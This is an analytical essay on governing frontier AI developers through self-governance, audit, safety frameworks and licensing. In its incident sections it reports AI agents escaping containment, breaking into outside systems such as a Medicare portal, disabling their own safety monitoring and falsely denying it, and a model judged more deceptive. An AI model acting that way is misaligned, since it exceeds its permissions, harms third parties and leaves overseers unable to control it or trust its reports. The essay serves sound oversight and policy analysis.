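# Self-Governance and External Audit of Frontier AI Developers

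## What has to be governed, and who could do it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Their models write software, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and some of the same abilities would help someone break into a hospital's network or make a biological weapon. The companies hold most of the knowledge about those dangers.

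Self-governance and external audit are two ways to hold frontier AI developers to safe practices. Under self-governance, a developer writes, applies and enforces its own safety rules. In an external audit, an outside party checks the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using evidence the public does not have. In older industries, professional licensing, industry bodies, certification and government regulation serve related purposes.

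American policy moved toward a mixture of self-governance and external audit in late 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September, and in December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as a path toward a standard of self-regulation. A developer could therefore soon be checked by an outside auditor that it hired, against controls that it designed. Whether that amounts to self-governance or to external audit depends on which tasks the developer and the auditor each perform.

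### What a developer decides

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as "at or near" the frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. It includes companies that train such models from scratch or substantially extend them, and leaves out the many businesses that only build products on someone else's model. The set of companies changes as the frontier moves.

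A developer makes a model by training it, which means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on text and then on tasks that a grader can score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. This would raise safety questions during training, which used to look like mere preparation. OpenAI's aspiration is for the documentation to be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but it concedes that such rigorous arguments are hard to make about AI models.

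Once a model works, the developer's own staff start using it, and it can cause harm before any rule that applies only at release takes effect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use highly capable models for AI research, with little outside oversight. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test of its models' hacking skills, run with some safeguards turned down. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

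Release is the decision that outsiders notice. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, assessed whether Astra had crossed it, and set out the stronger safeguards that release would require.

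Security of the weights matters throughout, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring and a rule that several people must approve access.

There is a fair amount of agreement about what developers should do at these points, but not about who should check that they do it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds that twelve companies' policies have several elements in common, including capability thresholds, weight security and safeguards on deployment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules: six state bills, the European Union's code of practice, an international pledge and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers adopt a safety framework,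 publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. CSIS finds no clear agreement on whether an outsider must test the models.

### The information gap and the cost of going first

Anyone who checks frontier AI developers starts at a disadvantage. Singer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. They say this creates an evidence dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait.

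Outsiders also lack basic facts that the developer has, such as which tests its model failed, which version it tested and how hard its staff tried to break the safeguards. Outsiders have only the product and whatever the company publishes. Brundage and colleagues point out that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether anyone softened or left out bad results. Outsiders who get more access usually work under a private contract, and the developer can influence the timing and scope of their work and what they may publish. Outsiders know even less about a model that only employees can use, because they can't try it themselves.

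A developer may also prefer to leave the gap open. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to argue that AI firms may have incentives to conceal or distort evidence of risk, or to avoid producing it. Avoidance is the hardest of these for an overseer to deal with, because a law that requires disclosure can't reveal the results of tests a company never ran.

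Some of the evidence describes how to get around safeguards or how a weapon might be made, so publishing everything would not be a sensible solution. Brundage and colleagues think much of it should stay confidential. If it does, someone has to examine it on the public's behalf.

Even full access would leave questions open, because developers do not fully understand their own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed, suspended access and wrote new tests. An outsider who had read every result from the earlier tests would have missed those failures too.

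The other difficulty is competition, since a developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers and researchers to one that does not. OpenAI made this argument in November 2026 when it called for shared limits on capability and said its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in rules that bind its rivals, so its claim is weak evidence of how large that disadvantage is. But Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about audits, which take money and time. If only some developers submit to audits, those developers bear the expense and the public is still exposed to the least careful companies.

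The two difficulties make each other worse. When buyers cannot tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, a less cautious company can make the same claims while spending less. Better information would let careful companies recover at least part of what they spend on testing. Ending the rivalry altogether would also have drawbacks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

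### The arrangements

Self-governance usually relies on a safety framework, which is the developer's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them and what safeguards they trigger. It can also include extensive internal checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a chief audit executive inside the company who would give its board more reliable information about its controls. This is still self-governance because the company employs the executive.

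Professional self-regulation governs individuals rather than companies. The members of an occupation, such as medicine, control who may enter it, how they must behave and who should be disciplined, usually under powers granted by law. This arrangement often gives licensed practitioners credentialed autonomy, the freedom to settle technical questions without an employer or client overruling them.

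A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or funds to make and enforce rules for its members, often under a public agency. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices stockbrokers in the United States under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before deployment.

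Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system or company meets a standard. In regulatory oversight, a public agency supervises developers using the powers a statute gives it, and those powers vary widely.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example by giving it fifty hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. An external audit may use that number, but the auditor also checks whether the developer tested the version it means to sell, whether it reported the bad runs, and whether the person who approved the release had seen them. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, to cover the study of organisations as well as models.) A model can do well in an evaluation even if its developer would fail an audit, for instance because nobody there has the authority to act on a bad result.

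Some work falls between self-governance and external audit. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would study its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure room on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. "Assessment" is a fair word for this work, which becomes an audit when the assessors hold the developer to a stated standard and reach a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

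Each arrangement distributes the same five jobs differently. The table gives the usual form of each.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who sees the evidence | Who judges | Who can impose a consequence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance | The developer | Its own staff | Its executives, with advice from safety staff | Its executives or board | The developer |
| Professional self-regulation | The profession, under powers from the law | The practitioner on the job; a panel after a complaint | The practitioner, then fellow members | The licensing body, against the individual | Members, through fees |
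| Self-regulatory organisation | The industry body, often with an agency's approval | The body's examiners | The body's staff and panels | The body, by fine, suspension or expulsion | Member companies, through levies |
| External audit | The developer, a standards body or the law | The auditor, under a duty of confidence | The auditor | Whoever relies on the report: a board, customer, insurer or regulator | Usually the audited developer |
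| Certification | A standards body or government | The certifier | The certifier | The certifier, by refusing or withdrawing the certificate | Usually the applicant |
| Regulatory oversight | The legislature and the agency | The agency, as far as the law lets it demand evidence | The agency, sometimes a court | The agency or a court | Taxpayers, or developers through fees |

Real schemes combine more than one row of the table. Under California's law, for example, as Singer and colleagues describe it, developers design their own risk management and public bodies gain powers to verify what the developers report.

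### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer called Tarn has a model ready to sell. Tarn's safety framework has a threshold for hacking ability much like the one OpenAI applied to Astra, and the model has probably crossed it. The safeguards stop nearly every request for help with an attack, but one tester bypassed them after nine hours. The safety team wants another six weeks, but a rival will release its model in three.

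Under self-governance, the chief executive decides. The safety team can write a memo, and the board can step in if someone informs it in time. If the chief executive says yes, people outside Tarn may never hear about the nine hours.

If the law forbade release without a licensed safety engineer's signature, the power to block a release would pass to an employee. Tarn could look for a more pliable engineer, but anyone who signed would put their licence at risk. The strength of that deterrent would depend on whether the profession's disciplinary panel considered nine hours adequate, and the panel would probably take up the question only after something had gone wrong.

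If Tarn belongs to a self-regulatory organisation that tests models before release, the organisation's examiners can withhold approval. If the rival is also a member, it faces the same rule, which removes much of Tarn's reason to hurry. But Tarn could resign unless the law or its customers require membership.

An external auditor would read the memo and the tester's log, interview the staff and report that Tarn has not met its own framework. The auditor cannot stop Tarn from releasing the model. That takes a board that will not proceed after such a report, or an insurer that will not cover the product. If the audit takes place once a year, the report may arrive months after the launch. A certifier cannot block the release either, but it can refuse a certificate, and Tarn then loses the customers who insist on one. Both the auditor and the certifier depend on others to act on their judgments,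 which fits the view of Brundage and colleagues that auditing complements internal safety work and regulation without replacing either.

A regulator can stop Tarn only if a statute authorizes it to. A June 2026 analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, noted that the California and New York laws require disclosure but do not empower regulators to halt a deployment. Under such laws, Tarn would file its documents and release on schedule.

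### Six tests

Tarn's case also suggests what any governance arrangement needs. The first requirement is expertise, because somebody has to know whether a nine-hour bypass is alarming or routine. Self-governance has an initial advantage here. The next requirement is access, because an expert who sees only the published summary will not learn that the bypass happened. Brundage and colleagues say adequate access includes training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, as well as the model itself.

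Independence means that the judge can reach an unwelcome conclusion without losing a job or a client. It is hard to combine with expertise, since the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for a developer or soon will. One member of the writing group for *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves give an idea of how small the pool of experts is, though they prove nothing about anyone's judgment.

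Sanctions work only if ignoring a refusal would cost the developer more than accepting it. Tarn stands to lose three weeks of sales to a rival if it accepts one, so a small fine would not deter it.

Whoever judges a model has to answer within the weeks that a release decision allows, and the standard they apply has to keep up with the models. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

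Public legitimacy is the hardest of the six to measure. It depends on whether the people who would suffer from a bad release have reason to accept the authority of a judge they did not choose. The judge's technical skill does not settle that. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The attacks may be unfair to the evaluators' work, but an arrangement that depends on those evaluators still has to keep public acceptance despite the attacks.

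## Safety rules that developers write and enforce themselves

Like Tarn's chief executive, the heads of real developers have safety frameworks to consult before releasing a model. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, such frameworks have become a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic logs its changes publicly, so its policy is a good example of what a developer can change and who has to agree.

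### From threshold to amendment

A framework begins with capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, has four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could sabotage the work of people who rely on them, and one covers the automation of research, which for now means AI research.

Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the rate that would occur without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. At the doubled rate, two years of progress would take one year. For example, if the effective scale of training normally grew ninefold in a year, it would instead grow about 81-fold.

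Anthropic has adjusted this threshold twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that the threshold refers to the speed of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had said in February that it was getting harder to rule out the previous version of this threshold, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was clarifying the threshold or conveniently avoiding it.

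The next step is to test the model. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy specified the tests in advance. Anthropic then replaced them with a written argument that the model is far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests can miss new dangers or signal danger too early. The drawback is that nobody can say beforehand which result would count as a failure.

Anthropic has sometimes fallen short of its own testing rules. According to a review of the policy's first year, still posted on its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so the scores may have been too low. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it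 relaxed the rules by allowing six months between rounds instead of three and removing the fixed margin. There was a case for both changes, since the shorter cycle had made teams rush, but Anthropic was assessing its own lapses and rewriting the rules it had broken.

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer is supposed to apply safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, limits on access and protection of the model's weights. The developer also sets the standard these safeguards must meet. In May 2025, Anthropic changed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

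Anthropic's staff then write up the evidence in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. After approving the report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

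Anthropic can redact the public version for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees see the full text. Before July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to see it.

The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. The company's changelog shows how often it has amended the policy.

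| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces pre-specified tests with a written argument; lengthens the testing interval |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Takes sophisticated insiders out of a security standard |
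| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates company plans from industry recommendations; adds Risk Reports and a roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold and the freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gives the trust powers over external review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the research threshold; narrows who sees unredacted reports |

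### The end of the unilateral pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI describes it, required safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. The second version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. These commitments naturally suggested that Anthropic would stop even if its rivals did not.

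Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that expectation. For each threshold, the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry measures on its own. The two differ greatly at the research threshold, where Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state, or a malicious employee, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security near the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment.

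Anthropic's promise to delay now applies in only two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained; Anthropic then has to match them. Neither case applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is probably when a pause would set Anthropic back the most. Anthropic says it may still pause then and would strongly consider it, but it has not promised to.

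Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers went first, careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, the lead author of the new version, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky expected some people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments, but argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, people who thought Anthropic could not drop its commitments had made an understandable mistake.

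Critics can use Anthropic's own words to argue that it broke a promise. In version 3.4 of its policy, the company says that its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. It also says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones race on, has not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore withdrew the commitment before it was tested. Some people may have relied on it by then. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, says that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice it was known for.

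Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had kept the power to revise its commitment. But if that answers the charge, the original commitment was weaker than it seemed, and so are the current ones, which Anthropic can change by much the same procedure. Giving up a promise openly before it is tested has some merit. A rule that forces a company to stop also gives its staff a reason to find that a model falls just short of the threshold, and they may report more honestly under a softer rule. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which safety arguments are good enough.

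Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not regard as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal, which was to develop, by January 2027, an internal method for getting past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding such flaws. Anthropic compared the two itself and declared the goal complete in October 2026. The goal is specific enough that someone with the data could repeat the comparison, but so far the public has only Anthropic's own report of the result.

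### When someone outside has to review the evidence

Version 3.4 requires external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the research threshold and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so none of them can veto that finding, but nobody outside Anthropic's governance can make it.

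If the clause applies, reviewers get the report with only the redactions that the law requires. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything, including criticism of the company, except confidential details. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. But it sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board, and by then the chief executive and the officer have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

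In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of all or part of a report, a veto over Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and a right to regular briefings. The power to request a review matters most because the trust can use it even when neither of the two conditions holds. However, this power does not let the trust stop a model, and the resulting review may be private.

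The wording of the clause became important in November, when Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the research threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this disclosure, dated 10 November, on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is going.

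Review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and it is unclear whether an expectation about future models means that any current model has crossed it. The table of plans in Anthropic's policy includes external review at this threshold, but Anthropic says in a footnote that the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on what the policy means, proposes changes to it and approves decisions under it.

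Outsiders could not easily check the November finding either, because Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind it. Such details can matter a great deal, as an earlier disagreement shows. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below the factor of two that the threshold requires, while METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

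Anthropic's staff can't always identify a significant acceleration in time. Zinner notes that on 2 November the company added an admission to its prospectus that it had failed to identify one until afterwards. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November finding in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. It appeared in the prospectus, where a misleading statement to investors can lead to a lawsuit.

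### What the developers gave up in 2026

These frameworks leave much to the developer's discretion. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic used that discretion to hold back work they could have continued.

The best case for self-governance is OpenAI's decision to drop its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported the decision in late September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. Internal researchers raised the concerns, according to *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Moveable Feed.

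The people who knew GPT-6.2 Astra best found the fault and got its release delayed, even though holding back a nearly finished product costs money. The model came out in November, so the delay probably cost OpenAI only weeks of sales. Outsiders cannot know whether any other model had similar results and went on sale anyway.

The pauses in training are harder to assess. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the environment meant to contain it. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic revealed this pause only around the start of September (Nolan, 2026,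 in *Fortune*), so nobody outside the company could have checked whether it was keeping to the pause while it lasted.

OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and followed a different event, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The two accounts may describe the same pause, with Condon reporting its announcement and OpenAI its start. Either way, the public depends on the company for the dates and the cause. Since the pause, OpenAI has run frontier training without live internet access, and a central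 system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. The delay did not follow an incident. Amodei attributed it to a decision to hold the company to a higher standard, so it seems to have resulted more from executive discretion than from any rule requiring a halt.

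Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the development of advanced AI, give a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which they consider slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The figure is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Both assessments could be right, since a delay can set a company back in a close race and still do little to postpone the danger. Anthropic mainly wanted the six weeks for security work, which could be very valuable if it stops a theft, and the forecast does not measure that benefit.

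Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping up this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless, and thinks the companies need to stop altogether.

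The cost of the delay to Anthropic is also uncertain. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81 billion. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, says the shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors thought the delay would be very costly.

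A reader raised a more basic doubt in the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement. The reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has a channel for anonymous reports, and its policy protects staff who use it. But someone with access to the training records could answer the question in an afternoon by checking the schedule.

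### How long it takes to hear about an incident

Self-governance also depends on developers reporting their own failures. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, a Fortune article from that month. Four days later it described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, which suggests that protecting its reputation was not its only aim.

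Still, the list of 19 cases may not be complete. Condon reports that Transluce, one of the groups OpenAI later invited to study its models, found signs that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had disclosed other activity involving the department but had not confirmed this detail. The department said it had found no evidence that its website or databases were affected, so the harm seems to have been slight. The episode matters mainly because it suggests that an outsider could find something missing from OpenAI's account.

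Delays in disclosure are harder to excuse when someone else's systems are involved. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. For up to three months, whoever ran the portal could not look for damage or fix the vulnerability because they did not know about the breach.

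OpenAI may have taken most of the summer to notice the breach, which would mean its monitoring was poor. Or it may have noticed early and been slow to tell anyone, which would mean the fault lay with its managers or procedures. The length of the delay does not show which of these happened. The two problems need quite different remedies, and a developer that wants to choose the right one needs an investigation by someone who was not responsible for what happened.

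### Internal audit

An internal audit function is a team of employees who check whether the company's controls work. The engineers who run a safeguard are responsible for it day to day, while the safety staff set requirements and monitor the results. The internal auditors examine both groups but run neither. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that frontier AI developers adopt this arrangement, long familiar in banks and other large companies, and appoint a chief audit executive.

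The most important feature of an internal audit team is whom it reports to. In standard practice, the chief audit executive reports to the board, usually through a committee of directors who are not managers. That committee approves the team's budget and any decision to dismiss the chief audit executive. The chief executive may handle the team's administration but should not be able to change its findings. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could not do this job, because the officer approves deployments and would be auditing his or her own decisions.

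Internal audits should cover more than the models. In the Medicare case, an internal auditor would establish when the first alert appeared, when someone realised whose system it was, and when a senior manager and the Australian government each found out. The auditor would compare those times with the company's incident rules, then check a sample of other cases to see whether this one was unusual. The auditor could use the same method to determine whether a training pause had really stopped the training.

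Auditors need training logs, incident records, unredacted risk reports and interviews with staff. An internal team has an advantage over almost any outsider in getting this access, because it can work on the premises all year and the company's secrets do not have to leave the building. The internal team also needs people who understand the technical work well enough to recognize an evasive explanation, and those people cannot come straight from the team under examination.

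Anthropic's policy calls for regular internal reviews, quarterly board updates on reports of noncompliance, and a third-party review roughly once a year. The third-party reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether the resulting decisions were safe. For example, the reviewer could confirm that the right people signed a Risk Report without assessing whether they should have signed it.

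Internal audit is not an outside check, because the developer employs the auditors and writes most of the rules they apply, and their report normally goes only to the board. Hiring an accounting firm would change little if the firm still reported only to the board. Internal audit is most useful when directors would act on a problem if they knew about it. If they know about it and go ahead anyway, the auditors can record their objection but usually cannot publish it or stop the release.

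## Licensed professions and their freedom to judge their own work

Members of some licensed professions have more power than an internal auditor to stop something they think is unsafe. Where the law requires an engineer's seal on structural drawings, an engineer who thinks a design is unsafe can withhold the seal, and the owner cannot lawfully build until a licensed engineer approves the design. Paying the engineer does not entitle the owner to that approval. This credentialed autonomy would be useful to anyone at a frontier developer who had to tell a chief executive to wait.

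### What the public gets for the monopoly

The classic economic account of this arrangement is *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (Arrow, 1963). It starts from the fact that patients cannot test a treatment before they undergo it, and that most people fall seriously ill too rarely to learn from experience which doctors are good. The doctor knows much more than the patient about what a treatment is likely to do, and both know this. Patients therefore let the doctor decide, and look for some assurance that the doctor will do so in their interest.

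Part of the assurance comes from limits on how doctors may behave. In Arrow's account, society expects doctors to give advice without regard to their own income, and to put accuracy ahead of pleasing the patient when they certify an illness for legal purposes. That certificate is the closest medical equivalent of a safety sign-off, since people other than the patient rely on it.

Arrow describes three ways the state can respond to uncertain quality. It can exclude unqualified people by requiring a licence, certify qualified people and let buyers choose, or do nothing. The right choice depends on how hard it is for buyers to judge quality themselves and how bad their mistakes would be. Frontier AI seems a strong candidate for a licence on both grounds. Certification alone is also a weaker option for AI than for medicine, because a patient who chooses a bad doctor suffers most of the harm,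 while a dangerous model may harm people who never bought it.

In *Professionalism*, the sociologist Eliot Freidson (2001) contrasts professions, where specialised workers control their own work, with markets, where consumers control it, and bureaucracies, where managers do. An occupation needs the state's help to get that control. Freidson (1989), in *Theory and the Professions*, explains that its leaders have to persuade the state that the work is valuable, that outsiders cannot evaluate it, and that members will not abuse a monopoly. The occupation offers training, a code of ethics and discipline, and in return its members get a near-exclusive right to do the work and to judge how well others do it.

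Licences and codes are fairly easy to get. Beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write codes of ethics, according to a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008). Abbott, whose *The System of Professions* studies how professions compete, thinks they survive because they have abstract knowledge, which lets them redefine problems and claim new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism. AI safety does not yet have much of this knowledge. A structural engineer can calculate the load a beam will bear and a colleague can check the calculation, but nobody can calculate from a model's weights whether it will deceive its users. A licensed AI safety expert would therefore be asking people to defer to judgments that other experts often could not verify.

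### How much of this AI research already has

A licensed profession controls entry through approved training and an examination. No general licence of this kind exists for training a frontier model or deciding that one is safe to release. Many people who do this work have doctorates, but a doctorate shows that someone can do research, not that they can judge whether a model is safe to release. Arrow reports a colleague's observation that medical licences guarantee training but not continued good performance as technology changes. AI methods change within months, so an examination would soon be out of date, and a licence would be worth little unless its holders had to requalify often.

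AI researchers have codes of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computing, has one that puts the public good first. But the association can do no more than expel a member who breaks the code, and people can work at OpenAI or Google without being members.

Some developers also require a personal sign-off, as Anthropic does from its Responsible Scaling Officer. But that officer's authority comes only from company policy, whereas an engineer's authority to withhold a seal comes from law. California protects some AI employees who report serious dangers, but this protection doesn't give them a right to refuse to approve a release.

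AI most clearly lacks a disciplinary body. A medical board can investigate a complaint, hold a hearing and take away a doctor's licence, after which no hospital in that state can employ the person as a doctor. An AI researcher who hid a bad test result might be fired, but could then work for a competitor that did not know about it. An AI ethics board could not fix this just by being stricter, because it cannot bar anyone from a task until the law reserves that task for licence holders.

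### The licence that few software engineers wanted

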